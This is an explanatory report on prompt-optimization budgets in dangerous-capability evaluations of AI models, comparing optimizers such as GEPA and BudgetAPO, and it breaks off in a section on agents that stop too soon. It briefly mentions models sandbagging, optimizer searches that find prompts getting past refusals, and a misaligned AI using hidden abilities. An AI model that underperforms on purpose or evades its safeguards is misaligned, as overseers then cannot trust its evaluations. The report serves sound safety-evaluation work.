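# How much prompt optimization budget dangerous-capability evaluations should spend

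## What does a dangerous-capability evaluation measure, and what does a budget buy?

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model could perform, or help a person perform, a task that would cause serious harm, such as breaking into a power company's network or building a biological weapon. AI developers run these tests before releasing a model, and some government bodies run their own. Companies use the results to apply their frontier AI frameworks, company policies that name a dangerous level of ability (a capability threshold) and specify what the company will do once a model reaches it. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), every member of that industry association has published such a framework, and all treat advanced cyberattacks as a key risk.

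The score on a dangerous-capability evaluation depends partly on the model and partly on how the testers ran it. A better prompt, an extra tool or a tenth attempt can turn a failure into a success. Searching for a better setup costs money, so the search ends at some point. If the score is still low then, the developer would like to conclude that the model is safe to release. How much confidence that conclusion deserves depends on how hard the testers searched.

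### From a threat to a decision

Under OpenAI's framework, for example, a model has "High" cyber capability if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations, for instance by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. Testing this directly would require a real criminal campaign, so developers use proxy tests. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, released in March 2026, OpenAI reviewed past incidents that did severe harm in these ways and found that each had required the same three skills: discovering advanced exploits (ways of turning a software flaw into access), automating an attack from end to end, and working consistently enough to scale up the damage or avoid detection. It then chose a proxy test for each skill.

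The proxy for the first skill was a set of capture-the-flag challenges (CTFs), in which the model must retrieve a hidden string, the "flag", by breaking into a program or cracking encryption. OpenAI used publicly available challenges of professional difficulty that each require at least two chained exploitation steps. The model worked on a Linux machine with common hacking tools and issued commands through a scaffold, which is software that gives a model tools, memory and a working procedure. A rollout is one run of the model on one challenge, together with its result.

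OpenAI ran 16 rollouts per challenge and reported a figure called pass@12. In general pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, give the usual formula. If c out of n rollouts succeeded, then

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to pick b things out of a. The fraction is the share of possible groups of k rollouts that contain no success at all. Suppose a model solves a challenge once in 16 tries. Its pass@1 is about 6%, and its pass@12 is 75%. With two successes the figures are 12.5% and 95%. So the choice of k is already a guess about the attacker, who may be able to retry all night or may get one shot before the account locks.

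The flag serves as the verifier, a reliable way to tell whether an attempt succeeded. Hacking has unusually many verifiers, since an intruder can generally tell when they have gained access. Verifiers are imperfect, so on ExploitGym, a harder hacking test, OpenAI accepts a captured flag only after a second AI system has confirmed that the model used the intended flaw and not a shortcut.

*Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* reports that the CTF scores of OpenAI's models rose from 27% for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max three months later. OpenAI responded by planning as though every new model might be "High", and it later applied that label to GPT-5.4 Thinking. It said it did not know whether the model deserved the label, because CTFs cover pre-scripted attack paths and isolated skills, so even excellent results do not prove that a model has the capability.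 OpenAI applied the label anyway because the model had met the company's warning level on all three proxies and the capability could no longer be ruled out.

Such labels can affect how a model is developed and released. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes how the company delayed parts of the development and release of GPT-6 Astra, its first model at the higher "Critical" cyber level, while it strengthened safeguards, and how it restricted access to the model's most advanced hacking abilities. By then OpenAI had retired the old CTF set because its models scored too high on it to be told apart.

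### Elicitation and the gap it leaves

Elicitation is everything testers do after training to bring out a model's best performance. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which evaluates frontier models, lists the main techniques in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*: prompts that encourage planning, access to tools, scaffolds, several copies of a model that criticise one another, and generating many answers and keeping the best. Fine-tuning, which is further training on the task at hand, is also a form of elicitation. AISI cites research in which such techniques improved performance as much as five to twenty times more training compute would have.

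The elicitation gap is the difference between a model's score under light elicitation and its score under strong elicitation. In a well-known case from 2024, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of the flaws in a benchmark of buffer overflows, a type of software flaw. Google's Project Naptime then gave the model a new scaffold without changing its weights, and it exploited 71% in a single attempt and 100% with several (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024, *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*). *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI evaluations, concludes that a capability claim that leaves out the elicitation behind it describes only a test configuration.

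People used to do most of this work by hand. A prompt optimizer is a program that automates part of it by writing prompts, testing them, and revising them to raise their scores. It needs a verifier, or at least a scoring rule, to compare prompts. It also needs held-out tasks, which testers keep out of the search and use only for the final score. Without them, an optimizer can raise its score by adding hints that help only on the practice tasks. Wei and colleagues, for example, took 90 solvable challenges from a high-school hacking competition, used 54 for development, and kept 36 for testing.

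### Paying once and paying every time

"Budget" here covers two kinds of spending. The search budget is the cost of finding a good prompt or setup. The evaluator pays it once, and anyone can then copy and reuse the prompt. The run budget is the cost of each attempt with the finished setup. If the search costs S and each attempt costs r, then m attempts cost S + m·r in total, or r + S/m each. For example, 40 challenges with 16 rollouts each make 640 attempts, so a search that costs 100 times as much as one attempt adds only about 16% to the cost of each.

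Wei and colleagues make nearly the same distinction, between "adaptation-time" and "deployment-time" compute. One of their techniques is hard to classify. After a failed attempt, the model reads the record of what went wrong and writes an addition to the prompt for its next try at the same challenge. This is prompt optimization, but they count it as deployment-time compute because the attacker has to spend that compute again on every new target. An optimizer that uses practice challenges to produce one prompt for all future targets belongs under adaptation-time compute, because the prompt can be reused.

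The distinction also affects how realistic an evaluation is. An attacker who has copied a program onto a private machine can reset it and try again indefinitely, so a large run budget is useful. An attacker facing a live login page that blocks intruders after a few errors can't do this. Wei and colleagues point out that such an attacker must make improvements beforehand, on other material, and then strike once. An evaluation that allows many attempts but little search may describe the first attacker fairly well and the second one badly.

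Evaluators count both budgets in several units.

| Unit | In the search budget | In the run budget |
|---|---|---|
| Rollouts | Trial runs that compare candidate prompts | Attempts per task, such as the 16 that OpenAI ran on each CTF |
| Tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) | Tokens in the trial runs, plus those the optimizer uses to write and revise | The cap on each attempt |
| Dollars | One bill for the whole search | A price per attempt |
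| Staff hours | Building scaffolds, reading failed runs, fixing what broke | Supervising runs and checking results |

Conversions between rollouts, tokens and GPU hours are only approximate. Rollouts vary widely in length. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported runs of up to 2.5 million tokens on easier CTFs, 50 million on harder ones, and 100 million on a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed that attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and its progress was still rising when it reached the token limit. Token counts are also hard to compare across models. On one set of reverse-engineering problems, GPT-6 Astra solved 99.2% with four attempts each, against 68.7% for its predecessor, while writing about a quarter as many tokens. Academic papers often measure budgets in GPU hours instead. Wei and colleagues,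 for example, allowed their hypothetical attacker eight hours on an Nvidia H100.

Staff hours are the hardest to quantify, and they can matter a lot. When OpenAI's experts had Astra attack a hardened browser, they supervised for safety but could not offer it ideas or expert knowledge, because they wanted to measure what it could do alone. Astra achieved working code execution after 29 hours. A human attacker working with the model would be free to offer that help.

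### Why evaluators remove the refusals

Commercial models are trained to refuse dangerous requests, and a score alone doesn't distinguish a refusal from a failure. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra scored 63.33% on 60 multiple-choice questions about the practical know-how behind biological threats, below the 80% that OpenAI treats as a warning level. Counting its 16 refusals as correct raised the score to 90%, above that level.

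Counting every refusal as a success can overstate a model's ability, since the model might have got some of those questions wrong. A cleaner method is to test a helpful-only model, a version trained without refusals. Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 5 in July 2026. The helpful-only version fell well short of being able to run an influence campaign by itself, and the ordinary version refused to try. Testing only the ordinary version would have shown the effect of its safeguards but not the model's underlying ability.

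Using a helpful-only model matters even more with a prompt optimizer, because an optimizer run on a model that refuses may spend its budget finding prompts that get past the refusals. That result is useful, but it measures the strength of the refusals. With a helpful-only model, the same budget goes toward finding out what the model can do. However, a helpful-only model can score lower than the original. On a protein-prediction test, Astra scored 0.40 and its helpful-only counterpart scored 0.35. OpenAI ran both and reported the higher score.

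### One success, many failures

A model that captures the flag in a hacking challenge has shown that it can do so, and no further testing will undo that result. People may still argue over whether the challenge resembles a real attack, or whether the model remembered a published solution. A failure is weaker evidence, because it shows only that the evaluators did not find a way to succeed with these prompts, these tools and this many attempts. There may have been no way, the next prompt might have worked, or the model may have been sandbagging, which means deliberately performing below its ability.

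Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, build this lopsidedness into a small model. They place danger on a single scale, let y* stand for an AI system's true level, and take the evaluation's estimate to be the highest level at which any test succeeded. Tests above y* always fail, so the estimate can be too low and never too high. The chance that it comes out no higher than some level y is

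exp(−∫ r(u) du), integrated from y up to y*,

where r(u) is the sensitivity of the tests at danger level u. If that integral equals 1, evaluators have a 37% chance of seeing nothing above y. If it equals 3, the chance drops to 5%. Elicitation spending can be thought of as buying a larger r.

So a failed search does provide evidence, and how much depends on the search. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives a formula for this. Let q₁ be the chance that a given search succeeds against a dangerous model and q₀ the chance that it succeeds against a safe one. Observing n independent failures multiplies the odds that the model is dangerous by [(1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀)]ⁿ. If a safe model cannot do the task at all, q₀ is zero, so one failure cuts the odds tenfold when the search would catch a capable model nine times in ten, but by only 10% when it would catch one time in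 ten. Repeated failures compound this way only if they are independent, and a thousand rollouts of one bad prompt mostly provide evidence about that prompt.

Kaur also argues that failed attempts to elicit harmful output can be informative when the behaviour is common. If evaluators want to know how often a model produces harmful output, and they suspect a rate as high as 1%, then 520 clean answers are stronger evidence than a single harmful one. But dangerous-capability evaluations usually test whether a model can do something at all, given the right setup. For that purpose, Kaur finds that a null result from ordinary prompting gives evaluators almost no information, however many prompts they use.

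OpenAI's Astra system card describes its capability results as a lower bound that more prompting, fine-tuning or longer rollouts might exceed. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) makes the same point about developers' evaluations generally, since an outsider with a better scaffold or more compute may get further. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) concluded that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability. Yet companies have to make decisions, and some of those decisions rely on a model's failure to reach a threshold. In the same system card, OpenAI concludes that Astra does not need "Critical" treatment in biology because it stayed under the threshold on all four current tests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), at OpenAI, put more effort into testing gpt-oss, an open-weight model that anyone can download and modify.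 Before its release, they fine-tuned it to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking, and it still did worse than o3, which OpenAI had already rated below "High".

Barnett and Thiergart hold that no amount of such testing can set an upper bound on a model's capabilities, because nobody has a principled way to tell when elicitation is complete. They allow one exception in principle. If the worry is human misuse, evaluators need only consider what humans could draw out of the model, so it would be enough to search more thoroughly than the attackers. The exception doesn't cover a misaligned AI acting by itself, which might use abilities that no human had found. For novel biological and chemical weapons, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sketches the human attacker as a program with millions of dollars and the support of recent PhDs from leading universities.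 OpenAI's framework, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), names prompt optimization among its elicitation methods and ties the resources for elicitation to those of the relevant threat actors, but gives no figure for them.

A low score, then, can at best support the comparative claim that no plausible adversary would get the model to do better with the money, time and skill available to them. To make that claim, evaluators need to know how much unsuccessful prompt search is enough to justify it.

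## How do automated prompt optimizers turn budget into higher scores?

An automated prompt optimizer usually has a language model write candidate prompts and spends nearly all of its budget on trial runs to compare them. In the experiments in *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025), each search requested between 17 and 92 new prompts and used roughly 1,800 to 7,100 trial runs to test them. Two optimizers with the same budget can therefore produce very different prompts, depending on how they use those runs.

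### Learning from scores alone

OPRO, an early design, shows a language model a list of earlier prompts with their scores and asks for a better one. Its paper, *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2023), aimed to show that a language model can optimize many kinds of objective through prompting alone. On some mathematical problems the search got stuck halfway because the model couldn't propose a change in the right direction. Promptbreeder, from the same year, treats prompts as a population. It ranks them by score, then mutates and recombines them, according to *Embedding by Elicitation* (Lin, Letham and colleagues, 2026).

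MIPROv2, which followed in 2024, searches for good instructions and worked examples together. It runs the model on practice tasks and keeps successful solutions as examples, while a language model drafts alternative instructions. It then tries combinations and uses their scores to update a statistical model that predicts which ones are worth trying next (Bayesian optimization). Its heaviest standard setting uses 18 instructions and 18 sets of examples, which gives 324 possible combinations for a single prompt. Collecting examples could be a problem in a dangerous-capability evaluation if the model almost never succeeds.

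OPRO, Promptbreeder and MIPROv2 use mainly scores to guide their search for better prompts. A score of 40% doesn't show why the other 60% of attempts failed, although the transcripts often do.

### How GEPA works

GEPA (Genetic-Pareto) has a language model read the transcripts to look for one prompt that helps across many tasks. The hacking agent that Wei and colleagues tested did something similar, but within a single challenge. GEPA works as follows.

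1. The user supplies a simple starting prompt, a set of practice tasks, a scoring rule and a budget of rollouts. GEPA splits the tasks into a feedback set and a validation set. It runs the starting prompt on every validation task and places it in a pool of candidates.
2. GEPA picks one candidate from the pool to revise.
3. It runs that candidate on a minibatch of three tasks from the feedback set. It saves the model's reasoning, its tool calls, the scores and any text that the grader produces, such as a compiler error.
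4. A language model reads the prompt and these records, works out what went wrong, and writes a revised prompt.
5. GEPA runs the revised prompt on the same three tasks. If the score doesn't improve, GEPA discards the revision.
6. If the score does improve, the revision joins the pool, and GEPA runs it on the whole validation set.
7. When the budget is gone, GEPA returns the candidate with the highest average validation score.

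In step 2, GEPA chooses from a Pareto front, which here means the candidates that do best on at least one validation task, leaving out any that another candidate equals on every task and beats on at least one. Suppose prompt A solves tasks 1, 2 and 3, prompt B solves only task 4, and prompt C solves only task 1. GEPA drops C because A also solves task 1 and solves two others. It keeps B despite its poor average because B contains some trick that A lacks. It then picks at random in proportion to the number of tasks on which each candidate leads, so it is three times as likely to revise A as B.

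The resulting prompts tend to be detailed instructions. One of the test systems answers questions by searching Wikipedia twice, and its starting prompt for the second search contained little more than the names of the inputs and the output. GEPA's version adds that the first search usually covers only one of the things in the question, and that the second should look for what is missing. In its example, the first document gives the population of a small parish but the question is about the wider region, so the second search should be for the region.

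### What the rollouts bought

Agrawal and colleagues tested GEPA on Qwen3 8B, a small open-weight model, and compared it with reinforcement learning, which changes the model's weights. They gave reinforcement learning 24,000 rollouts on every benchmark.

| Benchmark | Starting prompt | GEPA | Reinforcement learning | GEPA's rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that need several Wikipedia articles) | 42.33 | 62.33 | 43.33 | 6,871 |
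| HoVer (checking claims against several articles) | 35.33 | 52.33 | 38.67 | 7,051 |
| PUPA (answering without leaking private data) | 80.82 | 91.85 | 86.66 | 2,426 |
| IFBench (following precise instructions) | 36.90 | 38.61 | 35.88 | 3,593 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 27.33 | 32.00 | 38.00 | 1,839 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.70 | 51.95 | 51.26 | 1,839 |
| Average | 45.23 | 54.85 | 48.91 | 3,936 |

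MIPROv2, with nearly the same number of rollouts as GEPA, averaged 47.84. GEPA raised scores by at least 11 points on HotpotQA, HoVer and PUPA but by less than 5 on the other three benchmarks, and reinforcement learning did better than GEPA on AIME. On a second model, GPT-4.1 Mini, GEPA raised the average from 53.03 to 65.22, and the searches for all six benchmarks cost $86 in total.

Most of these rollouts went on validation. The HotpotQA validation set has 300 questions, and the search on Qwen3 8B wrote 64 new prompts. Each revision was tested on three questions before and after the change, which takes six rollouts, or about 400 for the whole search. That leaves about 6,500 rollouts, enough for 21 passes through the validation set. Those passes only determine which prompts are kept, and the prompt-writing model learns nothing from them. Counting only the rollouts it did learn from, Agrawal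 and colleagues found that GEPA needed between 79 and 737 to reach its best result. They suggest validating on fewer tasks, and later work has begun to test ways to reduce validation. *Explore More, Validate Less* (2026) tests variants that make 20 full validation passes to GEPA's 30, and on seven of ten combinations of model and dataset, one of those variants scores higher than GEPA.

The rule for choosing which prompt to revise also made a large difference. On four of the benchmarks, GEPA gained an average of 12.44 points with its Pareto rule, compared with 6.05 when it always revised the prompt with the best average score and 5.11 when it kept the best four prompts. Always revising the best prompt typically led to one quick improvement, after which the search used up its budget on failed attempts to refine that prompt.

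*Greedy Is a Strong Default* (2026), by contrast, found that the selection rule made little difference when language-model agents tuned the settings of machine-learning programs. On one task, replacing a rule that accepts only improvements with one that sometimes accepts a worse result changed the score by 0.0001. The agents made most of their progress with their first proposal. But a different family of models levelled off at the same score, so a better rule probably had little room to help. Selection should matter more when a task has several distinct tricks to discover, as a hacking challenge might.

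GEPA's gains also depend on the starting prompt and the system around it. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps on Locally Served Reasoning Models* (Giummarra, Baglieri et al., 2026) is a replication on two newer models. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, GEPA raised Qwen3.8-27B from 82.8% to 90.4% and DeepSeek V4 Flash from 85.2% to 90.8%. On HotpotQA, GEPA helped neither model. It returned the starting prompt for Qwen, and its small validation gain for DeepSeek did not carry over to held-out questions. The original 20-point gain on HotpotQA came from a system that had to write search queries. The replication instead gave the models the relevant paragraphs, mixed with irrelevant ones, which left less for a better prompt to improve.

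An optimizer's possible gain is limited by headroom, the distance between the starting score and the best score that any wording could reach. Nobody can observe that best score directly, and an optimizer's failure to find a better prompt doesn't prove that the headroom is zero. In *When Does LLM Orchestration Pay Off?* (2026), the optimizer GEPA failed to improve a strong prompt for a mathematics competition, but a hand-written prompt then did modestly better.

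Optimizers' scores differ more when they start from a bad prompt. *ESPO* (2026) gave several optimizers the same deliberately weak prompt, which averaged 31%. MIPROv2 reached 44%. GEPA and the paper's own optimizer, which both have a model write reflections on failures, scored 20 to 30 points higher than the older methods.

### When the budget is small

GEPA can use up a small budget on validation before it improves the prompt. *How Should a Prompt Optimizer Spend a Tight Budget?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave each optimizer 250 rollouts per search. It tested five models with between 8 billion and 120 billion parameters on seven benchmarks, with three searches for each pairing of model and benchmark. In 86% of those 105 searches, GEPA returned the starting prompt, "You are a helpful assistant," unchanged. On five of the seven benchmarks, the validation set had 300 tasks, so the budget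 ran out before GEPA had finished scoring the starting prompt.

The 86% figure reflects the set-up as much as GEPA itself, since a user with 250 rollouts could have chosen a smaller validation set. Even so, an evaluator who looked only at GEPA's final scores would conclude that prompt optimization barely helps these models, because GEPA averaged 59.9% against 59.0% for the starting prompt. Liu and colleagues' own optimizer, BudgetAPO, averaged 63.5% with the same number of rollouts.

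BudgetAPO has no separate validation set. It chooses one small slice of tasks at the start, and scores every candidate on that slice. In each round a language model reads up to three failed attempts and writes two new prompts, and BudgetAPO keeps a new prompt only if it beats the current one. To decide how large the slice should be, it first runs the starting prompt on 16 tasks and measures σ, the standard deviation of the scores from task to task. An average over s tasks has a standard error of σ/√s. If τ is the standard error that the user will tolerate, then

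s = (σ/τ)².

On SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions, σ was about 0.48. With the default τ of 0.10, that gives s = (0.48/0.10)² ≈ 23 tasks. On a steadier instruction-following benchmark, σ averaged 0.23. The formula gives only about 5 tasks there, so BudgetAPO uses its minimum of 10.

Precision uses up rounds of revision. After the 16 trial runs and one pass to score the starting prompt, each round costs 2s rollouts. With 250 rollouts BudgetAPO can afford 11 rounds when s is 10, but only 4 when s is 23. Halving τ to 0.05 would call for 92 tasks on SuperGPQA, and the budget wouldn't cover a single round. (BudgetAPO caps the slice at 30 to prevent this.)

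The formula works poorly when a model fails every trial task, which could easily happen in a dangerous-capability evaluation. The measured σ is then zero, so BudgetAPO uses its minimum of 10 tasks. If a new prompt raised the true success rate from 0% to 5%, it would still fail all 10 tasks about 60% of the time, and BudgetAPO would discard it. On a pass-or-fail test, GEPA's minibatch of three would miss the improvement about 86% of the time. Partial credit for the intermediate steps of an attack would give either optimizer more information.

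We can learn little about that situation from the main benchmarks in both papers, because even the lowest starting score was above 25%. Agrawal and colleagues report one early experiment that began near zero, in which GPT-4o wrote programs for graphics chips on 35 tasks. As the search went on, the share of tasks where its program was both correct and faster than the standard version rose from almost 0% to more than 20%. GEPA optimized for the same tasks used to report the result, so the experiment is closer to a determined attack on known targets than to a test of general skill. The prompt-writing model could also learn from compiler errors when an attempt failed.

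Liu and colleagues also varied the budget on two models. The table gives the average score, in percent, over the seven benchmarks.

| Rollouts | BudgetAPO on Gemma-4-31B | GEPA on Gemma-4-31B | BudgetAPO on GPT-OSS-20B | GEPA on GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 68.4 | 66.6 | 64.9 | 59.2 |
| 250 | 71.6 | 67.1 | 65.2 | 60.1 |
| 300 | 71.5 | 66.9 | 66.2 | 60.0 |
| 500 | 71.2 | 69.6 | 65.2 | 65.1 |
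| 1,000 | 71.6 | 71.9 | not tested | not tested |

A budget curve plots score against optimization budget, and its shape can differ between optimizers even on the same model. On Gemma, BudgetAPO stops improving at 250 rollouts. GEPA's score barely changes up to 300 rollouts, then rises until it is slightly above BudgetAPO's at 1,000. On GPT-OSS-20B, most of GEPA's improvement came between 300 and 350 rollouts, when the budget became large enough for the first validation pass on the five larger benchmarks. A flat stretch can therefore mean either that the model has little room left to improve or that the optimizer hasn't properly started.

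### Coding agents that read the logs

The newest approach drops the search loop. In *Coding Agents are Strong Prompt Optimizers*, Singh, Gautam and colleagues (2026) gave an ordinary coding agent, Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 5, a folder of logged runs and a one-paragraph request to write better instructions. The model under test was GPT-5.4-mini with reasoning turned off. The agent wrote small programs to count failures across all the runs, read the runs that looked informative, and wrote a file of rules without ever testing them.

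On four benchmarks, one such pass raised scores by an average of 16.6 points. GEPA gained 10.9 points using the same pool of practice tasks. SkillOpt, an optimizer that accepts an edit only if it improves a validation score, gained 5.3.

The individual results are more mixed. On a simulated telecom help desk, the agent's rules raised the success rate from 19.2% to 39.2%, while GEPA's prompt lowered it to 17.5%. On spreadsheet tasks, GEPA scored 60.7% and the agent 51.3%. On a retail help desk, they differed by less than a point, which is far too little to be meaningful with 40 test tasks. GEPA had only 120 rollouts per search, a small fraction of what Agrawal and colleagues gave it, although doubling the budget on the telecom tasks produced the same prompt. When Singh and colleagues also gave the search methods a separate validation set, GEPA overtook the agent on retail, and SkillOpt overtook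 the agent on telecom at a cost of $74.70.

Each pass by the coding agent cost about $1.60, excluding the logged runs, which an evaluator would normally already have from the first attempt at the test. The agent's advantage seems to come from seeing all the runs together. It found that the model had made up an identity detail in 16 of 50 telecom runs and that 123 of 284 calls to one tool were exact duplicates. It also found that the model had never taken a payment, though some faults could not be fixed without one. GEPA, which looked at three runs at a time, never wrote a rule about payments.

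Statistics can also lower scores. When Liu and colleagues replaced one of the three failed attempts in BudgetAPO's feedback with a table of failure counts, scores fell by 8.8 points on average across three benchmarks. The two findings are compatible, since the coding agent uses its counts to decide what to read. Of the 816 actions that Singh and colleagues classified, 184 computed statistics and 510 inspected individual runs.

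An evaluator can add this to almost any test with little extra budget and no further access to the test environment. Singh and colleagues caution that the agent can't discover behaviour that the logs don't contain, so it may help little where the model has never come close to a working approach. An evaluator can also use the agent's rules as the starting prompt for a search, and spend the rollouts on improving them.

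### Does it matter which model writes the prompts?

Either the model under test or a different model can write the prompts. In Agrawal and colleagues' main experiment, Qwen3 8B gained 9.62 points by revising its own prompts. That might not have worked a year earlier, when *Revisiting OPRO* (2024) found that small models were too weak as prompt writers for OPRO to be effective.

How much a stronger writer helps depends on what the optimizer asks of it. Fatahi Bayat, Aminnaseri and colleagues (2026), in *Reflective Prompt Tuning through Language Model Function-Calling*, kept GPT-4.1 as the model under test and tried four different writers. With GEPA, the average score stayed between 61.3 and 62.9 whichever model wrote the prompts. With their own optimizer, RPT, replacing GPT-5-mini with GPT-5 raised the average from 68.5 to 74.3. RPT runs each prompt on the whole practice set, groups the failures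 into recurring problems, and hands the writer a report together with all the earlier reports. A strong model can do more with that much material than with three transcripts. (RPT also began from better prompts on some tasks, so its lead over GEPA is partly a head start.)

Other swaps have made less difference. When Liu and colleagues replaced BudgetAPO's prompt writer with another model, the average score fell from 71.2% to 70.6%, though they ran only one search per benchmark for this comparison. *AT-AT* (2026) describes an agent that rewrites another agent's tools after studying its logs. With GPT-5.6 Sol or Kimi K3 in place of Claude Opus 4.7, it still produced a significant gain on telecom tasks. Scores on airline tasks fell, but not significantly. Singh and colleagues did not test how much their method depends on the coding agent.

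Evaluators who also plan to fine-tune may not get a better model from higher-scoring prompts. *P^2O* (2026) uses optimized prompts to help train a model. Prompts written by Kimi-K2, a stronger model, scored higher than those written by the model being trained, but training with them produced a worse model.

All of these comparisons use general tasks such as question answering, mathematics and customer service. The writer's own knowledge might matter more in virology or exploit development, because the writer's instructions in GEPA include adding specialist facts that the model under test may lack. Using a strong writer is a sensible precaution, and even an expensive model would usually add little to the bill, because a search with thousands of rollouts may need fewer than a hundred calls to the writer. Liu and colleagues don't count those calls in their budget.

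### Reusing a prompt on another model

Prompts optimized on one model can also raise another model's score. Agrawal and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 Mini the prompts that GEPA had found on Qwen3 8B, unchanged. Its average score rose by 9.00 points, from 53.03 to 62.03. That is about three quarters of the 12.19 points that GEPA gained by searching on GPT-4.1 Mini directly, and more than the 5.64 points that MIPROv2 gained by doing so.

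Most of the benefit came from tasks where a prompt can explain a procedure. HotpotQA scores rose by 27.67 points, while LiveBench-Math scores rose by about 1. Instructions for running a second search help any model that has to do one, but a prompt can't add much mathematical skill.

This evidence comes from one pair of models, both small and now well behind the frontier. If the pattern holds more widely, evaluators could do much of their prompt search on a cheap model and finish on the expensive one, or start each new evaluation with the best prompts from the last. Attackers could likewise do much of their search on an open-weight model that nobody is monitoring.

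Optimized prompts transfer less well between tasks. Liu and colleagues tested prompts optimized for each of five benchmarks on the other four. On average, a prompt raised the score on its own benchmark by 7.1 points and lowered it on the others by 0.3, although prompts for two instruction-following benchmarks also helped on each other. A prompt tuned on a proxy test, such as capture-the-flag challenges, may therefore do little for a real intrusion, and a modest score on the proxy doesn't show what a prompt search on the real task would have found.

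*When Prompt Optimization Becomes Jailbreaking* (Shamsi, Chekuru et al., 2026) found that the same tools can also get more harmful output from models with safeguards.

### Why a rollout count is not enough

If an evaluator reports that a model stayed below a threshold after "1,000 rollouts of prompt optimization", that figure means little unless the evaluator also states which optimizer ran, which model wrote the prompts and how noisy the task is.

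Papers measure budget in different units. Lin and colleagues give each search 30 evaluations, but each evaluation scores a prompt on 250 to 500 questions, so a search uses 7,500 to 15,000 model answers. The smaller number therefore doesn't mean a stricter budget than Liu and colleagues' 250. Lin and colleagues' optimizer also receives only the average score for each prompt, never a failed attempt, so it needs far more answers than GEPA to detect that a prompt has a problem, and it doesn't identify the problem.

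Even when budgets are measured in the same unit, the choice of optimizer matters a great deal. On Gemma-4-31B, GEPA needed 1,000 rollouts to match what BudgetAPO achieved with 250. Task noise also matters, because noisier tasks need a larger slice of examples to test each prompt, which leaves fewer rounds of revision. With 1,000 rollouts, BudgetAPO could make 48 rounds on a task that needs a slice of 10 examples, but only 20 on one that needs 23. The rollout count also doesn't reflect which model wrote the prompts, a choice that moved RPT's average score by almost 6 points.

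## How far do lightly prompted scores fall short?

Many benchmark scores come from one fixed prompt that nobody has adapted to the model. HELM, a widely used benchmarking framework from Stanford, typically works this way. In *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models*, Aali, Mohsin and colleagues (2025) tested how much higher HELM's scores would be with better prompts. They ran six models on seven benchmarks of general reasoning, mathematics and medicine, and compared HELM's prompt with four alternatives. The first kept HELM's instruction and changed only the format, using DSPy, a programming framework for building prompts. The second also asked the model to reason step by step before answering (chain-of-thought prompting). Two optimizers, MIPROv2 and BFRS, produced the others. BFRS is the simpler optimizer. It tries random sets of worked examples and keeps the best. The table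 gives average scores in percent.

| Model | HELM's prompt | Same instruction, new format | Chain-of-thought | Better of the two optimizers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 64.8 | 65.1 | 69.4 | 69.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 61.4 | 61.7 | 66.2 | 66.2 |
| GPT-4o | 61.0 | 59.7 | 65.7 | 65.9 |
| o3 Mini | 70.9 | 73.2 | 72.7 | 73.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 57.2 | 59.2 | 64.0 | 64.2 |
| Qwen3 4B | 47.8 | 49.3 | 59.0 | 60.4 |

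Models scored 6 points higher on average with their best prompt than with HELM's, and their ranking changed on five of the seven benchmarks. On MedCalc-Bench, which asks for calculations from patient notes, Claude 3.7 Sonnet trailed o3 Mini by 13 points under HELM's prompt but was slightly ahead when each model used its best prompt.

The optimizers contributed very little of this gain. Across all models and benchmarks, chain-of-thought prompting raised the average score from 61.4% to 66.2%, and the optimizers raised it to 66.3%. They ran only 13 to 16 trials each, so the result is weak evidence about what a long search would find. On MMLU-Pro, where the optimizers had just 70 questions to learn from, MIPROv2 lowered Llama's score from 64.7% to 56.5%.

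o3 Mini was the only one of the six trained to reason before answering, and it gained the least. A model that already reasons has less to gain from a request to do so. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, show how much this can distort a measured gap. They ran Qwen4-Max, a commercial flagship model, with its reasoning mode off. On MATH-500, chain-of-thought improved its score by 2.7 points over a baseline in which they simply asked for the final answer. It improved by 16.0 points over a baseline in which they wrote the opening of the answer themselves and stopped the model 16 tokens later. The model was the same and so were the questions. In the first baseline, however, it had ignored the request and written long answers 79% of the time.

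The choice of baseline can determine whether a prompting method appears to help or hurt. When Ariel and colleagues showed 29 smaller models five solved examples, the models' average score on grade-school mathematics fell by 5.7 points if the researchers asked for the answer and rose by 2.9 points if they forced one. The examples had taught the models to answer briefly, which stopped them from reasoning. So a small elicitation gap may only mean that the "light" condition already included much of the elicitation. The strongly elicited score matters more for a decision about risk than the size of the gap.

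### Agents that leave their budget unspent

An agent can also score poorly because it stops too soon. In experiments published in June 2026, researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 write instructions for a smaller model that composed poems. A hidden judge scored the poems, and the agent had to work out what the judge liked. The agent's budget was the number of poems it could submit for scoring as it worked. This task is a kind of prompt optimization, so the results are directly relevant to evaluators who use an agent to optimize prompts.

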